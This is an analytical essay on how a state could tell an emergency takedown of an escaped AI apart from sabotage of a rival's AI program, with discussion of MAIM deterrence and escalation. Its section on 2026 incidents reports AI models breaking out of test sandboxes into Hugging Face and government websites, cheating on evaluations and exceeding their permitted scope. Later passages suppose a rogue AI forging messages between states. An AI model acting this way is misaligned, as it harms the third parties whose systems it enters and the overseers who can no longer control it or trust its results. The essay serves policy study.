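# Telling an emergency AI takedown apart from strategic sabotage of a rival's AI program

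## What are the two acts, and why is the difference urgent now?

An emergency takedown disables an AI system, or the computers it runs on, to stop a danger that the system poses to everyone. Strategic sabotage damages or delays a rival's AI program to gain or keep an advantage over that rival. The act is easy to classify when a company shuts down its own misbehaving model, but when one state disables or damages computers in another, the second state has to work out which act it has suffered.

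An emergency takedown and strategic sabotage differ only in motive. Either could be a cyber operation, a severed power supply or a missile strike, and either could set the target back an afternoon or a year. A government that attacks because it sincerely but wrongly believes a foreign model has escaped is still carrying out an emergency takedown. If its aim is to hold a rival back, the attack is sabotage, even if the rival's model happens to have escaped and the attack makes everyone safer. Motives can also be mixed, as when a defense minister backs an operation to delay the rival and a science adviser backs it to stop the danger. The best available test is then probably whether the government would have acted without the danger.

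For example, two rival states, A and B, each have an advanced AI program. A concludes that a model in B's largest data center has escaped its operators, but B denies this. A disables the center for ten days, and B's AI program stalls while A's continues.

B can see the outage and who gained from it, but not why A acted. A has to guess whether to believe B's denial. The model may never have escaped, it may have escaped without B's officials knowing, or they may know and not want to admit it. A may also have its facts wrong. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), relying on CNN's reporting, describes how an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report in spring 2026. The report falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and American forces made preparations to intercept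 the ship.

### Why one data center matters

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, runs in warehouses full of specialized chips, and the biggest warehouses draw as much power as a small city. There are not many of them. *AI data centers*, a survey by the research group Epoch AI based on satellite images and permits, covered 86 sites in September 2026, which the group estimates held 44% of the world's AI computing. Ownership is even more concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owning 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's calculations from chip purchases.

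The sites also differ greatly in size. Huawei's center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Several developers can also share a center. Epoch AI lists three companies, including Anthropic, as users of Colossus 2. If a country lost its largest center for ten days, a good part of its frontier work could stall, including the work of companies that had nothing to do with the alarm.

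The model itself is less tied to one place. Once trained, it is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can run it on other suitable chips. Running a copy takes much less computing than training, which needs a giant site. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that a lot of AI computing lies outside the leading companies, so an escaped model would probably have somewhere else to run. This is an inference, since Epoch AI was writing about the industry's growth rather than escapes. If State A disabled B's largest center, it would almost certainly stall B's program but might not stop the model.

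### Two separate fears

Why would A care what happens inside B's data center at all? Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, give two reasons. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.)

One danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it. If B loses control of a powerful enough system, everyone is in danger, including A and B. The other danger is that B keeps control. Hendrycks and colleagues consider what a state could do if it alone had superintelligence, "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". For instance, it might locate all its rivals' nuclear submarines and so weaken their ability to strike back. A lead large enough to prevail over every rival, including the nuclear-armed ones,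 is called a decisive strategic advantage.

If B opens its records and proves that its engineers fully control the model, anyone worried about an escape should be reassured, but anyone worried about B's dominance has more reason to worry. Yet both fears can lead to the same attack. Hendrycks and colleagues write that "in either event" states may threaten to sabotage the project, and their proposal for deterrence, mutual assured AI malfunction, rests on that threat. A state that followed their reasoning could disable B's center out of either fear or both, and B could not tell which from the choice of target. A state may also commit strategic sabotage because it fears what its rival will become, not because it is greedy.

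### Prevention, preemption and deterrence

Strategists call an attack preemptive if it responds to an imminent threat, and preventive if it stops a threat that may grow later. Preventive attacks were seriously discussed early in the nuclear age. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to thwart its rise, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

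Strategic sabotage is usually preventive, because it targets a rival's future lead. Taking down a model that has already escaped seems closer to preemption. Governments find preemption much easier to defend in public, so a saboteur has good reason to call its attack a takedown. But a real takedown can also be preventive. A could honestly fear a model that is still contained but will be dangerous in six months, and attack it now for everyone's safety.

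B wants to deter A from attacking and can try to do so in two ways. Deterrence by denial means making the attack fail, so B might guard its center well or spread its work over several sites so that no single outage matters much. Deterrence by punishment means making A suffer for attacking, so B might make clear that it will retaliate.

Denial doesn't require B to judge A's motive, because good defenses work against any attacker. But if B has hardened its center against sabotage and the model inside does escape, outsiders trying to help will find it harder to shut the center down. Punishment requires B to judge A's motive before it responds, unless it is willing to retaliate against a state that may have helped it.

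### The break-ins of 2026

Most of this was hypothetical until the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with reduced safeguards and no direct access to the internet. The models reached the internet anyway and looked for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) called this an "unprecedented cyber incident", and a week later said it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model involved.

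The dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its fuller account published on 26 August, are relevant to the example of A and B. An OpenAI team noticed unapproved internet access in late May. In early July, the staff who led the response to a related outage did not realize how significant the models' actions were, and testing resumed. By 11 July the models were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, and the company connected it to the attack the next day. According to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), Hugging Face had meanwhile reported the attack to the local police without knowing whose models were responsible.

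If a foreign government had asked OpenAI on 15 July whether any of its models had escaped its control, the company's leaders could probably have said no in good faith, but they would have been wrong. B's denial in the example could also be sincere but mistaken.

The models' reasons would also have been hard to guess from outside. OpenAI found that 93% of the test problems the models discussed with one another came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Most of the models had already got the right answer by cheating. Many continued the intrusion into Hugging Face because they wrongly reasoned that the grading required more than the answer, but this didn't raise their scores. An investigator who saw only the intrusion, with dozens of servers affected and private data taken, would surely have suspected espionage before cheating on a test.

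Booth reports that observers call the incident the first real-world instance of loss of control. OpenAI is a little more guarded. It calls the incident a "warning shot" and writes that today's capabilities "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". The models plainly acted against their operators' wishes. It is less clear whether the operators could readily stop them, because for weeks the operators did not understand that there was anything to stop. They began halting the test runs the same day the alarm came.

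The disclosure prompted Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations, with the earliest cases in April. It published the findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two organizations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. Anthropic wrote that none of the models had copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape. It judged the cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their disposition to act as their makers intend. A misconfiguration had left an internet connection open, and Claude, which had been told it was offline, treated real systems as part of the exercise.

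In September Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. It had found a fourth break-in, from January, and had then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding anything else as severe. Anthropic now attributed the behavior to biased reasoning, in which the models discounted signs that they were on the real internet, and to recklessness in pursuing a narrow task. It still found no coordination between models, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. These were modest cases, and Anthropic had complete records of what its models wrote and did and could rerun them from any point, yet its account of why they did it changed in about six weeks. A foreign intelligence service observing B's data center from outside would have far less evidence.

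Testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute produced more cases. OpenAI says the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted scope of a hacking exercise that began on 25 July. Two involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved another lab's. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an incident, reported by the institute on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The testers had given the model internet access deliberately, rather than leaving a connection open by mistake.

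The Australian incident is the closest case to the example because it crossed a border and involved a government. OpenAI said in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology dated 28 September, that its models had accessed Australian government websites in June in ways it had not authorized. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) that this was the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website. The models had been looking up statistics about Australia to answer questions in an internal test.

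OpenAI found the intrusion in August and told Australian officials on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the delay "way too long" (ABC News, *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026) and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. On 2 October the company disclosed that a model had also obtained unpublished fire statistics from an agency in New South Wales.

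The harm in Australia seems to have been slight. The models reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but there is no sign that they reached patient records. Australia is also a close ally of the United States, where OpenAI is based. Between rivals, the same facts would have been much harder to handle. Officials would have been told, about three months late, that the other country's model had acted by itself during a test, and they would have had to decide whether that was an explanation or a cover story.

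None of these incidents called for a foreign takedown, and Hugging Face and OpenAI stopped the July intrusion themselves. But the incidents make B's denial less credible than it would have been a year earlier. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written in December for the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy organization, Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. If Verma is right, A can't rely on B's word even when B is honest, and B can't disprove A's claim by pointing out that its own monitors have found nothing.

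## What does mutual assured AI malfunction propose?

Mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposed form of deterrence in which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set it out in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call any attack on a rival's AI project a maiming attack, whether covert interference or a missile strike.

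Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is partly a forecast and partly advice. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the forecast that great powers will use force to stop a rival from developing superintelligence alone, because they will fear for their survival. The forecast doesn't depend on anyone adopting MAIM. The advice is about how to arrange threats of force so that they restrain everyone and don't end in war.

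### From fear to restraint

The argument starts with what a state could do if it alone had superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) develop this point more fully in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* than the original paper did. (Adam Khoja is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs.) They expect such a state to develop new weapons faster than anyone else could respond, and they think this speed matters more than any particular weapon. Other countries can live with most military disadvantages, but this one might undo nuclear deterrence altogether. Promises wouldn't help much. In their example, an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

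All of that assumes the builder keeps control of its AI, but losing control would endanger its rivals too. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* predicts that rivals will threaten or carry out sabotage because either outcome puts them at risk, so they don't need to know which is coming before they decide to stop the project.

They also have the means to stop it. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too big and too hot to move underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja, writing in September 2025, called security at most labs "remarkably lax" and thought a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A lab could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would slow it down in a race. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it.

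Finally, if B's leaders expect A to wreck the project before it is finished, they have less reason to start it. This is mainly deterrence by denial, but it is unusual because A makes the project fail by attacking it rather than by defending something of its own.

Suppose, for illustration, that B values winning at 100 and must spend 10 on the project. If rivals will stop the project with probability p, B's expected gain is 100(1 − p) − 10, so B expects to lose by going ahead only if p is above 90%. If the rivals also impose a punishment worth 40 whenever they intervene, the threshold falls to about 64%. The threshold rises with the value B places on winning, which is one reason critics doubt that sabotage alone would deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja think that even if a state presses on, the threat could steer it away from the riskiest methods.

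### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses as an escalation ladder, which runs from quiet and narrow measures up to open and broad ones.

The bottom rung is espionage, in which A's agencies find out what B is building and how far along it is. This damages nothing, but the rest of the ladder depends on it, since A has to know what to attack and whether it needs to. The next rung is covert sabotage, in which A disrupts the project and hides the interference. B may notice only disappointing results and blame its own engineers. After that comes an overt cyberattack, in which B can tell that somebody is disrupting its work, even if it doesn't know who.

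The next rung is physical attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues present it as a last resort for stopping the project itself. The top rung is wider hostilities, in which A threatens things unrelated to AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this changes the kind of deterrence. MIRI counts the lower rungs as denial, because they interfere with the project, and says wider hostilities move into punishment.

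According to MIRI, A has reason to escalate in stages instead of starting with whatever is most likely to work. B gets a chance to back down at each stage, and A doesn't know in advance how well the milder measures will work. Small steps may also convince B that A is serious.

This reasoning fits a project that B is choosing to pursue. If B has lost control of a model, its leaders may want to stop it but be unable to, so more pressure on them would be useless. A government carrying out an emergency takedown would have little reason to start at the lowest level of escalation and wait for B to respond. It would probably pick the mildest measure it expected to work immediately, which could be an overt cyberattack or worse. B might see this as the late stage of a confrontation whose early stages it had missed.

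### The red line

A red line is an announced or understood limit whose crossing triggers a response. Hendrycks and colleagues propose drawing one at an intelligence recursion, which is fully automated AI research where AI systems design their successors. AI that assists human researchers doesn't cross this line. In a post that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. He says that this would probably take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it.

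A recursion is a natural place to draw the line because it could turn a small lead into a huge one. American and Chinese AI may be only months apart, but if one country's research ran at machine speed, a few months might be enough for it to pull away for good. People would also give up most of their oversight during a recursion, leaving AI systems largely free to decide what the next system is like. Hendrycks and Khoja think that even the allies of a state that started a recursion would be gravely concerned, because a loss of control would threaten them too.

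Mutual assured AI malfunction sets no sharp line for when a state would attack a rival's AI program, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it doesn't need one. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. But Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threat to attack anyone who reaches "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, would be too vague to influence a rival. They want governments to keep talking about how they would respond to particular developments. If the talks fail, they write, early escalations "themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed." Critics doubt that outsiders would notice in time that a rival had crossed it.

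A and B face another difficulty because a recursion and an escape are different events. A state could keep a recursion under firm control, at least for a while, and a model could escape with no recursion under way. The models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were trying to cheat on a test. If A told B for years that it would maim a recursion and then disabled a data center over an escaped model, A would be acting outside its announced rule. B would have had no warning that an escape could bring an attack, and might well conclude that the rule had been a pretext.

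### Measures to keep the standoff stable

Hendrycks and Khoja expect that, without further measures, poor information and sudden breakthroughs will push states into striking early or by mistake. MAIM's recommendations are meant to reduce that danger. The simplest forms of MAIM need no treaty, but the more stable ones include verification and enforcement.

One recommendation is to make the escalation ladder clear to everyone beforehand. If B knows that A would answer a recursion with a limited cyberattack, B is less likely to mistake that cyberattack for the start of a general war. Another is to build data centers far from cities. A missile strike on a remote site kills fewer bystanders, so the attacked government is under less pressure to escalate.

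Under MAIM, states should not harden their AI projects so heavily that rivals would see it as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* explains that if projects could withstand cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would be left, and the situation would be "dangerously unstable."

Labs still need some security, though, because terrorists could steal a powerful model. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) say a standoff like MAIM could work only if security is strong enough to keep models from spreading to non-state groups, yet weak enough for states to watch and sabotage one another's projects. A government that hardens its data centers for ordinary reasons might make them too secure for the standoff to work. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a state hardens its project while refusing transparency and negotiation, its rivals will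 have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. That seems too confident. A state might also refuse inspectors because it suspects they are spies, and harden its sites because it expects an attack.

Inspections are supposed to reduce the guesswork. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of maiming gives states leverage to demand them, so that they "need not rely on espionage alone to decide whether maiming is justified." The measures they list include checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspections of data centers. If A knew which sites ran dangerous projects and which ran only ordinary AI services, such as public chatbots, it could leave the ordinary ones alone, though this is harder when one site does both.

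The most cooperative measure is a joint off-switch, which would let rivals halt a dangerous project by an agreed method, without an attack. It is the only measure here that would be useful for an emergency takedown as well as for deterrence, though states would still have to work out how to build and trust it.

### Where the nuclear comparison stops

The name MAIM imitates MAD, or mutual assured destruction, the standoff between nuclear powers. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford gives the example of the United States and China. If either attacked with nuclear weapons, the other could very probably still retaliate with devastating effect, so neither attacks. MAIM borrows the idea that rivals can be safer when each is vulnerable to the other.

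A nuclear power under MAD threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state under MAIM disables a rival's AI project before any attack, to keep the rival from gaining the power to make one. Hendrycks and Khoja draw this contrast and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They call MAIM preemption, though by strategists' definitions it would often be prevention, and the Center for AI Safety uses the term "preventive sabotage."

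MAIM is also meant to be shorter-lived than MAD, which has helped prevent nuclear war for decades. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM can hold for some years, until states move to arrangements they can verify.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, the ability to establish who carried out an attack. A state that expects its project to be sabotaged has a reason to hold back, no matter who would do it. This is right about deterrence before an attack, but afterward B has to decide whether to retaliate and against whom, and it can't judge the motive of an attacker it hasn't identified.

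### Safety and rivalry in one threat

TIME's op-ed *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published the same week as the paper, applies the theory to the United States and China. In its example, Beijing has overtaken the American labs and is close to building a superintelligence that can improve itself. The United States would be in grave danger "regardless of whether Beijing could maintain control over what it was building," and might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers. According to the op-ed, Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin could be expected to do the same if the Americans reached that point first.

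This makes the motive for a maiming attack very hard to isolate, even for the attacker. One test of an emergency takedown is whether the government would have acted if the AI had not endangered everyone. A government following MAIM would have, because it would also find a superintelligence under Beijing's firm control intolerable. By that test, a typical maiming attack is strategic sabotage, even when the attacker sincerely fears a loss of control. Hendrycks and Khoja would call it self-defense, and it may be, but self-defense against a rival's power is a different aim from protecting everyone, including the rival.

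The op-ed says that one purpose of MAIM is to maintain strategic advantage, and it urges the United States to expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks. If an American government later disabled a Chinese data center and said that it had acted only for safety, Chinese officials could cite these passages to dispute that claim.

Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage the other's AI projects to be common knowledge, meaning that A is ready, B knows it, A knows that B knows it, and so on. They also value attacks that leave few traces, since these are less likely to provoke a public crisis. A further problem is that this secrecy is in tension with common knowledge, though the two are not strictly contradictory, because a state can advertise what it is able and willing to do while hiding what it has done.

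This combination is bad for B, though. B knows that A is prepared to sabotage its work and that good sabotage looks like a fault, so B becomes a little suspicious of every serious fault. If A did attack quietly, B would get no explanation, and if B blamed its own engineers for the failure, it would learn nothing about any red line. A quiet emergency takedown would have the same problem, because A could tell B about the danger only by admitting to the attack.

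### Yudkowsky's treaty

Two years before MAIM, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed, for a different reason, that states be willing to attack data centers. Yudkowsky helped found the field of AI alignment and leads research at MIRI. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky's reply in TIME on 29 March, *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough*, argued that a pause was far too little because superhuman AI built under anything like present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth.

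Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track every AI chip sold, and cap the computing power that anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

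Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. On 31 March Yudkowsky explained that he meant the members should destroy the site by conventional means, even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He said they should announce this publicly well in advance, because he thought both world wars had started from a lack of clarity about what countries would fight over. He conceded that treaties normally bind only their signatories and that striking an outsider would be extraordinary, but cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

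Both proposals assume that outsiders can detect dangerous AI progress and stop it by force, but only Yudkowsky's treaty requires the enforcers to give up their own large training runs. Under the treaty, China would need to see that the United States "is not seeking an advantage." Under MAIM, A can keep developing AI as long as it stays short of the red line, and A gains ground whenever it sets B back. If A had closed its own big clusters before bombing B's, B would find it harder to argue that A was trying to get ahead. B could still suspect A of cheating in secret, or of wanting to freeze the two countries' ranking because it suited A.

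A strike under the treaty would also be easier to interpret in other ways. B would know who attacked and what reason they gave. The line B had crossed would be a building full of chips, which is much easier to observe than a change in how a lab does its research. MIRI kept this preference in its later work. *Refining MAIM* recommends red lines at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, and Barnett and Scher favor an internationally agreed off-switch that leads to a halt.

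Like Yudkowsky, Hendrycks and Khoja want verified agreements. Yudkowsky would have states make the agreement first and then use force against those who defy it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to come first, because they think wary rivals won't open their data centers to inspection without a strong reason, which that threat could provide.

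## Why does a safety takedown look like a disarming strike?

No agreement of this kind exists yet, so if A disabled B's largest data center tomorrow, B's officials would have to judge the attack by what they could see. They would most fear a disarming strike, an attack meant to remove a rival's ability to compete or fight back. They would have to decide within hours whether to put forces on alert and whether to retaliate, and nearly everything they could observe by then would fit an emergency takedown about as well as a disarming strike.

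### The first hours

The first thing B learns is what A targeted. If a model had escaped, A would target the center that trains and runs it, but A would also choose that center to slow B's program. A less obvious target might not reveal A's motive either. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists what an out-of-control AI would depend on to survive: data centers, networks, power, robots and production facilities. A could also target these to cripple B's economy.

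Even if A is sincere, its method of attack can make it look aggressive. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) asked how American authorities could cut the power to a rogue system on their own soil. They point to two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. If A cut the grid connection and the model kept running, A would have to strike again, at the generators or the building itself, and B would see this as an attempt to finish the attack.

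The attack would probably come while B's program was advancing fast. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless AI work. They think either might risk it if the rival's best AIs were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating pace. The motive there is fear of the rival's dominance, but they also argue that people could stop an uncontrolled AI only before it became superintelligent, so a government worried purely about safety would also rush to act then.

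A would probably give no warning, whether its motive was safety or sabotage. A saboteur would keep quiet so that B can't defend the center, while a sincere government might do so because B has already denied the escape and could block the takedown. It might also worry that the model is reading its operators' messages, in which case a warning to B's engineers could reach the model too. Gruetzemacher treats an AI that deliberately undermines human control as an intelligent adversary that adapts to whatever people do to stop it.

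Even a rescuer who did no more than necessary could cause a great deal of damage, so B may not be able to infer the motive from the extent of the damage. Gruetzemacher argues that containment has to last until people have eliminated the threat, because a contained system may have left dormant copies on other devices and could start again as soon as anyone relaxed. The framework's most severe class of response involves shutting down power and production and accepting catastrophic collateral damage. A saboteur who wanted a head start without a war might do far less damage.

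If A were sincere, it would announce afterward that B's model had escaped and that A had acted for everyone's sake, but a saboteur could just as easily say the same. Silence would be hard to interpret too. A saboteur may deny everything, while a sincere government may stay quiet because it fears retaliation or wants to protect the spies who discovered the escape.

A takedown gives A an advantage over B whatever A's reason for it. A has to stop the computers that run a dangerous model in order to stop the model, and B needs those computers for its research. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI may advance so quickly that a difference of several months gives a massive strategic advantage. If so, even a ten-day delay to B's research helps A. But B can't treat this gain as proof of sabotage, because A would gain just as much if it were sincere.

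### Why B may doubt that there was an emergency

B can't easily check A's claim, because some of the evidence is in B's own systems, which A has just switched off. Even when those systems are running, B's operators may not know what their model has done. For example, Hugging Face announced the July break-in before OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible.

The rest of the evidence is A's secret intelligence. If A learned of the escape from a spy or by hacking into B's center, publishing the proof would expose the source. B could also reasonably ask whether the same hackers had planted it. The intelligence might even be wrong, like the AI-written report about a Chinese ship that Biddle describes.

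Outsiders had more evidence of nuclear weapons tests than they would have of an AI model's escape. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive samples after the Soviet Union secretly tested a nuclear device in Kazakhstan. An escaped model leaves nothing in the air to collect. Other countries might find traces if it had broken into their computers, but they would still have to work out whose model it was.

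That could take longer than B has. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND, an American research organization, ran four times. The players acted as the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to the newsletter *FP! Week In Review, Briefly #12* (2025), the suspects ranged from China to terrorists to a rogue AI, and the intelligence agencies in the scenario took a week to conclude that it was the AI. The week was scripted, so it doesn't measure how fast real agencies work, but the scenario's designers evidently thought a week of confusion was plausible.

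B also has to consider that a real danger can serve as a pretext. Since the break-ins of 2026, any government that wants to disable a rival's data center can cite documented cases of models acting against their operators' wishes.

American discussion of the subject gives Chinese officials some grounds for suspicion. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, names large-scale loss of control as one of five ways AGI could affect the balance between the United States and China. It also recommends that the U.S. government rehearse when and how it might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. Jacob Stokes of CNAS, a former White House official, went further at an online event, according to a South China Morning Post article quoted by the blogger ludditus in *Quick Luddite Notes*. He said American agencies should begin assessing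 what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including military strikes on Chinese data centers.

Deciding beforehand how much proof to require could be ordinary caution, since it makes a government less likely to act on a bad report, but in Beijing it could easily sound like a search for an excuse. 观察者网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha, calls the CNAS proposal "reckless in the extreme" in its headline. It relays the charge that the think tank had turned a hypothetical technology into a reason to attack Chinese civilian infrastructure. CNAS doesn't speak for the American government, but B's analysts would surely remember the episode if a Chinese data center went offline.

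A's pretext could be a true claim about the model. A could wait for a real but minor escape, like those OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, and use it to justify a delay it already wanted. So if B's engineers confirmed the escape, they would know that A was right about the danger but learn little about its motive.

### When a rogue AI looks like the rival's weapon

The escape itself may look like an attack by the other country. A catalytic nuclear war is one that a third party sets off between two nuclear-armed states. Strategists have usually imagined that party as a smaller state or a terrorist group. In September, Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear weapons, suggested in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (2026) that it could be an AI that pays for its own computing and keeps itself running without human help.

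Such an AI could provoke a war without aiming to. It might break into sensitive systems for some purpose of its own while two states were already in a crisis. A frightened government that detected the intrusion, without firm proof of who was behind it, might believe that its adversary controlled the AI.

Suppose B's model escapes and gets into A's military networks. A's leaders conclude that B is using the model as a weapon, and they disable B's largest data center to stop the attack. They believe they are defending themselves against B, rather than protecting everyone or holding B back. B's leaders never ordered an attack, so the strike looks unprovoked to them.

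B can make the same mistake. After the outage, its engineers might find an unfamiliar AI moving through the country's networks. It could be the model that A was trying to stop, but they could easily take it for part of A's attack. B would then become more certain that A was lying, although the model would be the best evidence that A was telling the truth.

Panda adds that an AI of this kind could stage a cyberattack on one state and blame the other, or forge alarming or calming messages between them. B would then have to determine whether A had carried out the attack, and whether the explanation given in A's name came from A.

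Panda grants that people can debate how plausible these scenarios are. The models that broke into Hugging Face were trying to do well on a test, which is very different from forging diplomatic messages. But officials could much more easily mistake a rogue AI for a rival's weapon if it appeared in the wrong network at a bad time and they assumed the worst.

### Mixed motives

A's own leaders may be unable to say which motive led them to act. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that if the United States or China thought the other was close to superintelligence, it might fear subjugation, or fear that the technology would endanger humanity. The same cabinet could have both fears, and a single outage in the rival's program would address both.

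The best test available is still whether A would have attacked without the danger, but it can give odd results. Suppose A's cabinet values removing the danger at 6 and delaying B at 6, and puts the risks of attacking at 10. Neither benefit outweighs the risks by itself, but together they do. A would not have attacked without the danger, so the test classifies the attack as an emergency takedown, although A would not have attacked without the benefit of delaying B either. If both benefits rise to 12, A would have attacked just to delay B, so the test classifies the attack as strategic sabotage, even though the cabinet now values removing the danger twice as much.

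The wish for an advantage can also affect what A believes. Officials who would welcome a delay to B's program may, without lying, find weak evidence of an escape more convincing than they otherwise would. B could fairly ask whether A would have disabled an ally's data center on the same evidence, and A might not know. There may be no single answer to whether the takedown was a safety measure or sabotage, even for someone who has read every document from A's cabinet room.

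### What A will do next

In the first hours, what A will do next matters more to B than what A intended or gained. B has already lost the data center, and its remaining decisions, such as whether to alert its forces, retaliate or invite A's experts in, should depend mainly on A's next move. B can estimate A's gain fairly easily but can't infer A's intention from it. At this stage, A's intention matters to B mainly as a clue to A's plans, though it matters a great deal later, when governments argue over blame and compensation.

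Even if B judges A's motive correctly, it can only roughly predict what A will do next. A sincere government would probably stop once the model had stopped, and a saboteur would probably strike again whenever B caught up. But if a sincere A believed that copies had spread, it might disable three more data centers by evening, since containment of the kind Gruetzemacher describes could require that. A saboteur who wanted only a short delay might do nothing more.

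B also needs to know whether the model really escaped, even if it has decided that A acted maliciously. If copies are loose, B's own people are in danger and B should hunt for the copies.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that at the start of the year B gives A a 1% chance of carrying out an emergency takedown against it and a 9% chance of carrying out strategic sabotage. If the center then goes offline and B establishes that A did it, the odds of emergency to sabotage are 1 to 9, or a 10% probability of an emergency.

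Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of evidence, has B multiply those odds by a likelihood ratio. This is how many times likelier the evidence is if A is sincere than if A is a saboteur:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | emergency) ÷ P(evidence | sabotage)

Both acts require the outage, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that A is sincere stays at 10%. A's statement is slightly stronger evidence, because some saboteurs would deny everything. If a sincere state is 1.2 times likelier to make the statement, the odds become 1.2 to 9 and the probability rises to about 12%. Evidence eight times likelier from a sincere state would have raised it to about 47%, but A would probably have to give up something valuable to supply evidence that strong.

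Several weak clues together are still weak evidence. If the target, means, timing, secrecy, damage and statement each favored an emergency by a factor of 1.2, and all six were independent, together they would roughly triple the odds and bring B to 25%. But they aren't independent, because a saboteur who plans to pose as a rescuer will choose the target, timing and statement to fit that story.

B's starting point matters at least as much as the evidence:

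| B's starting probability of an emergency | After A's statement (ratio 1.2) | After strong evidence instead (ratio 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1% | about 7% |
| 10% | about 12% | about 47% |
| 50% | about 55% | about 89% |

A close ally might start near the bottom row and believe A after one piece of strong evidence, but a bitter rival in the top row would still think sabotage far more likely after seeing the same evidence.

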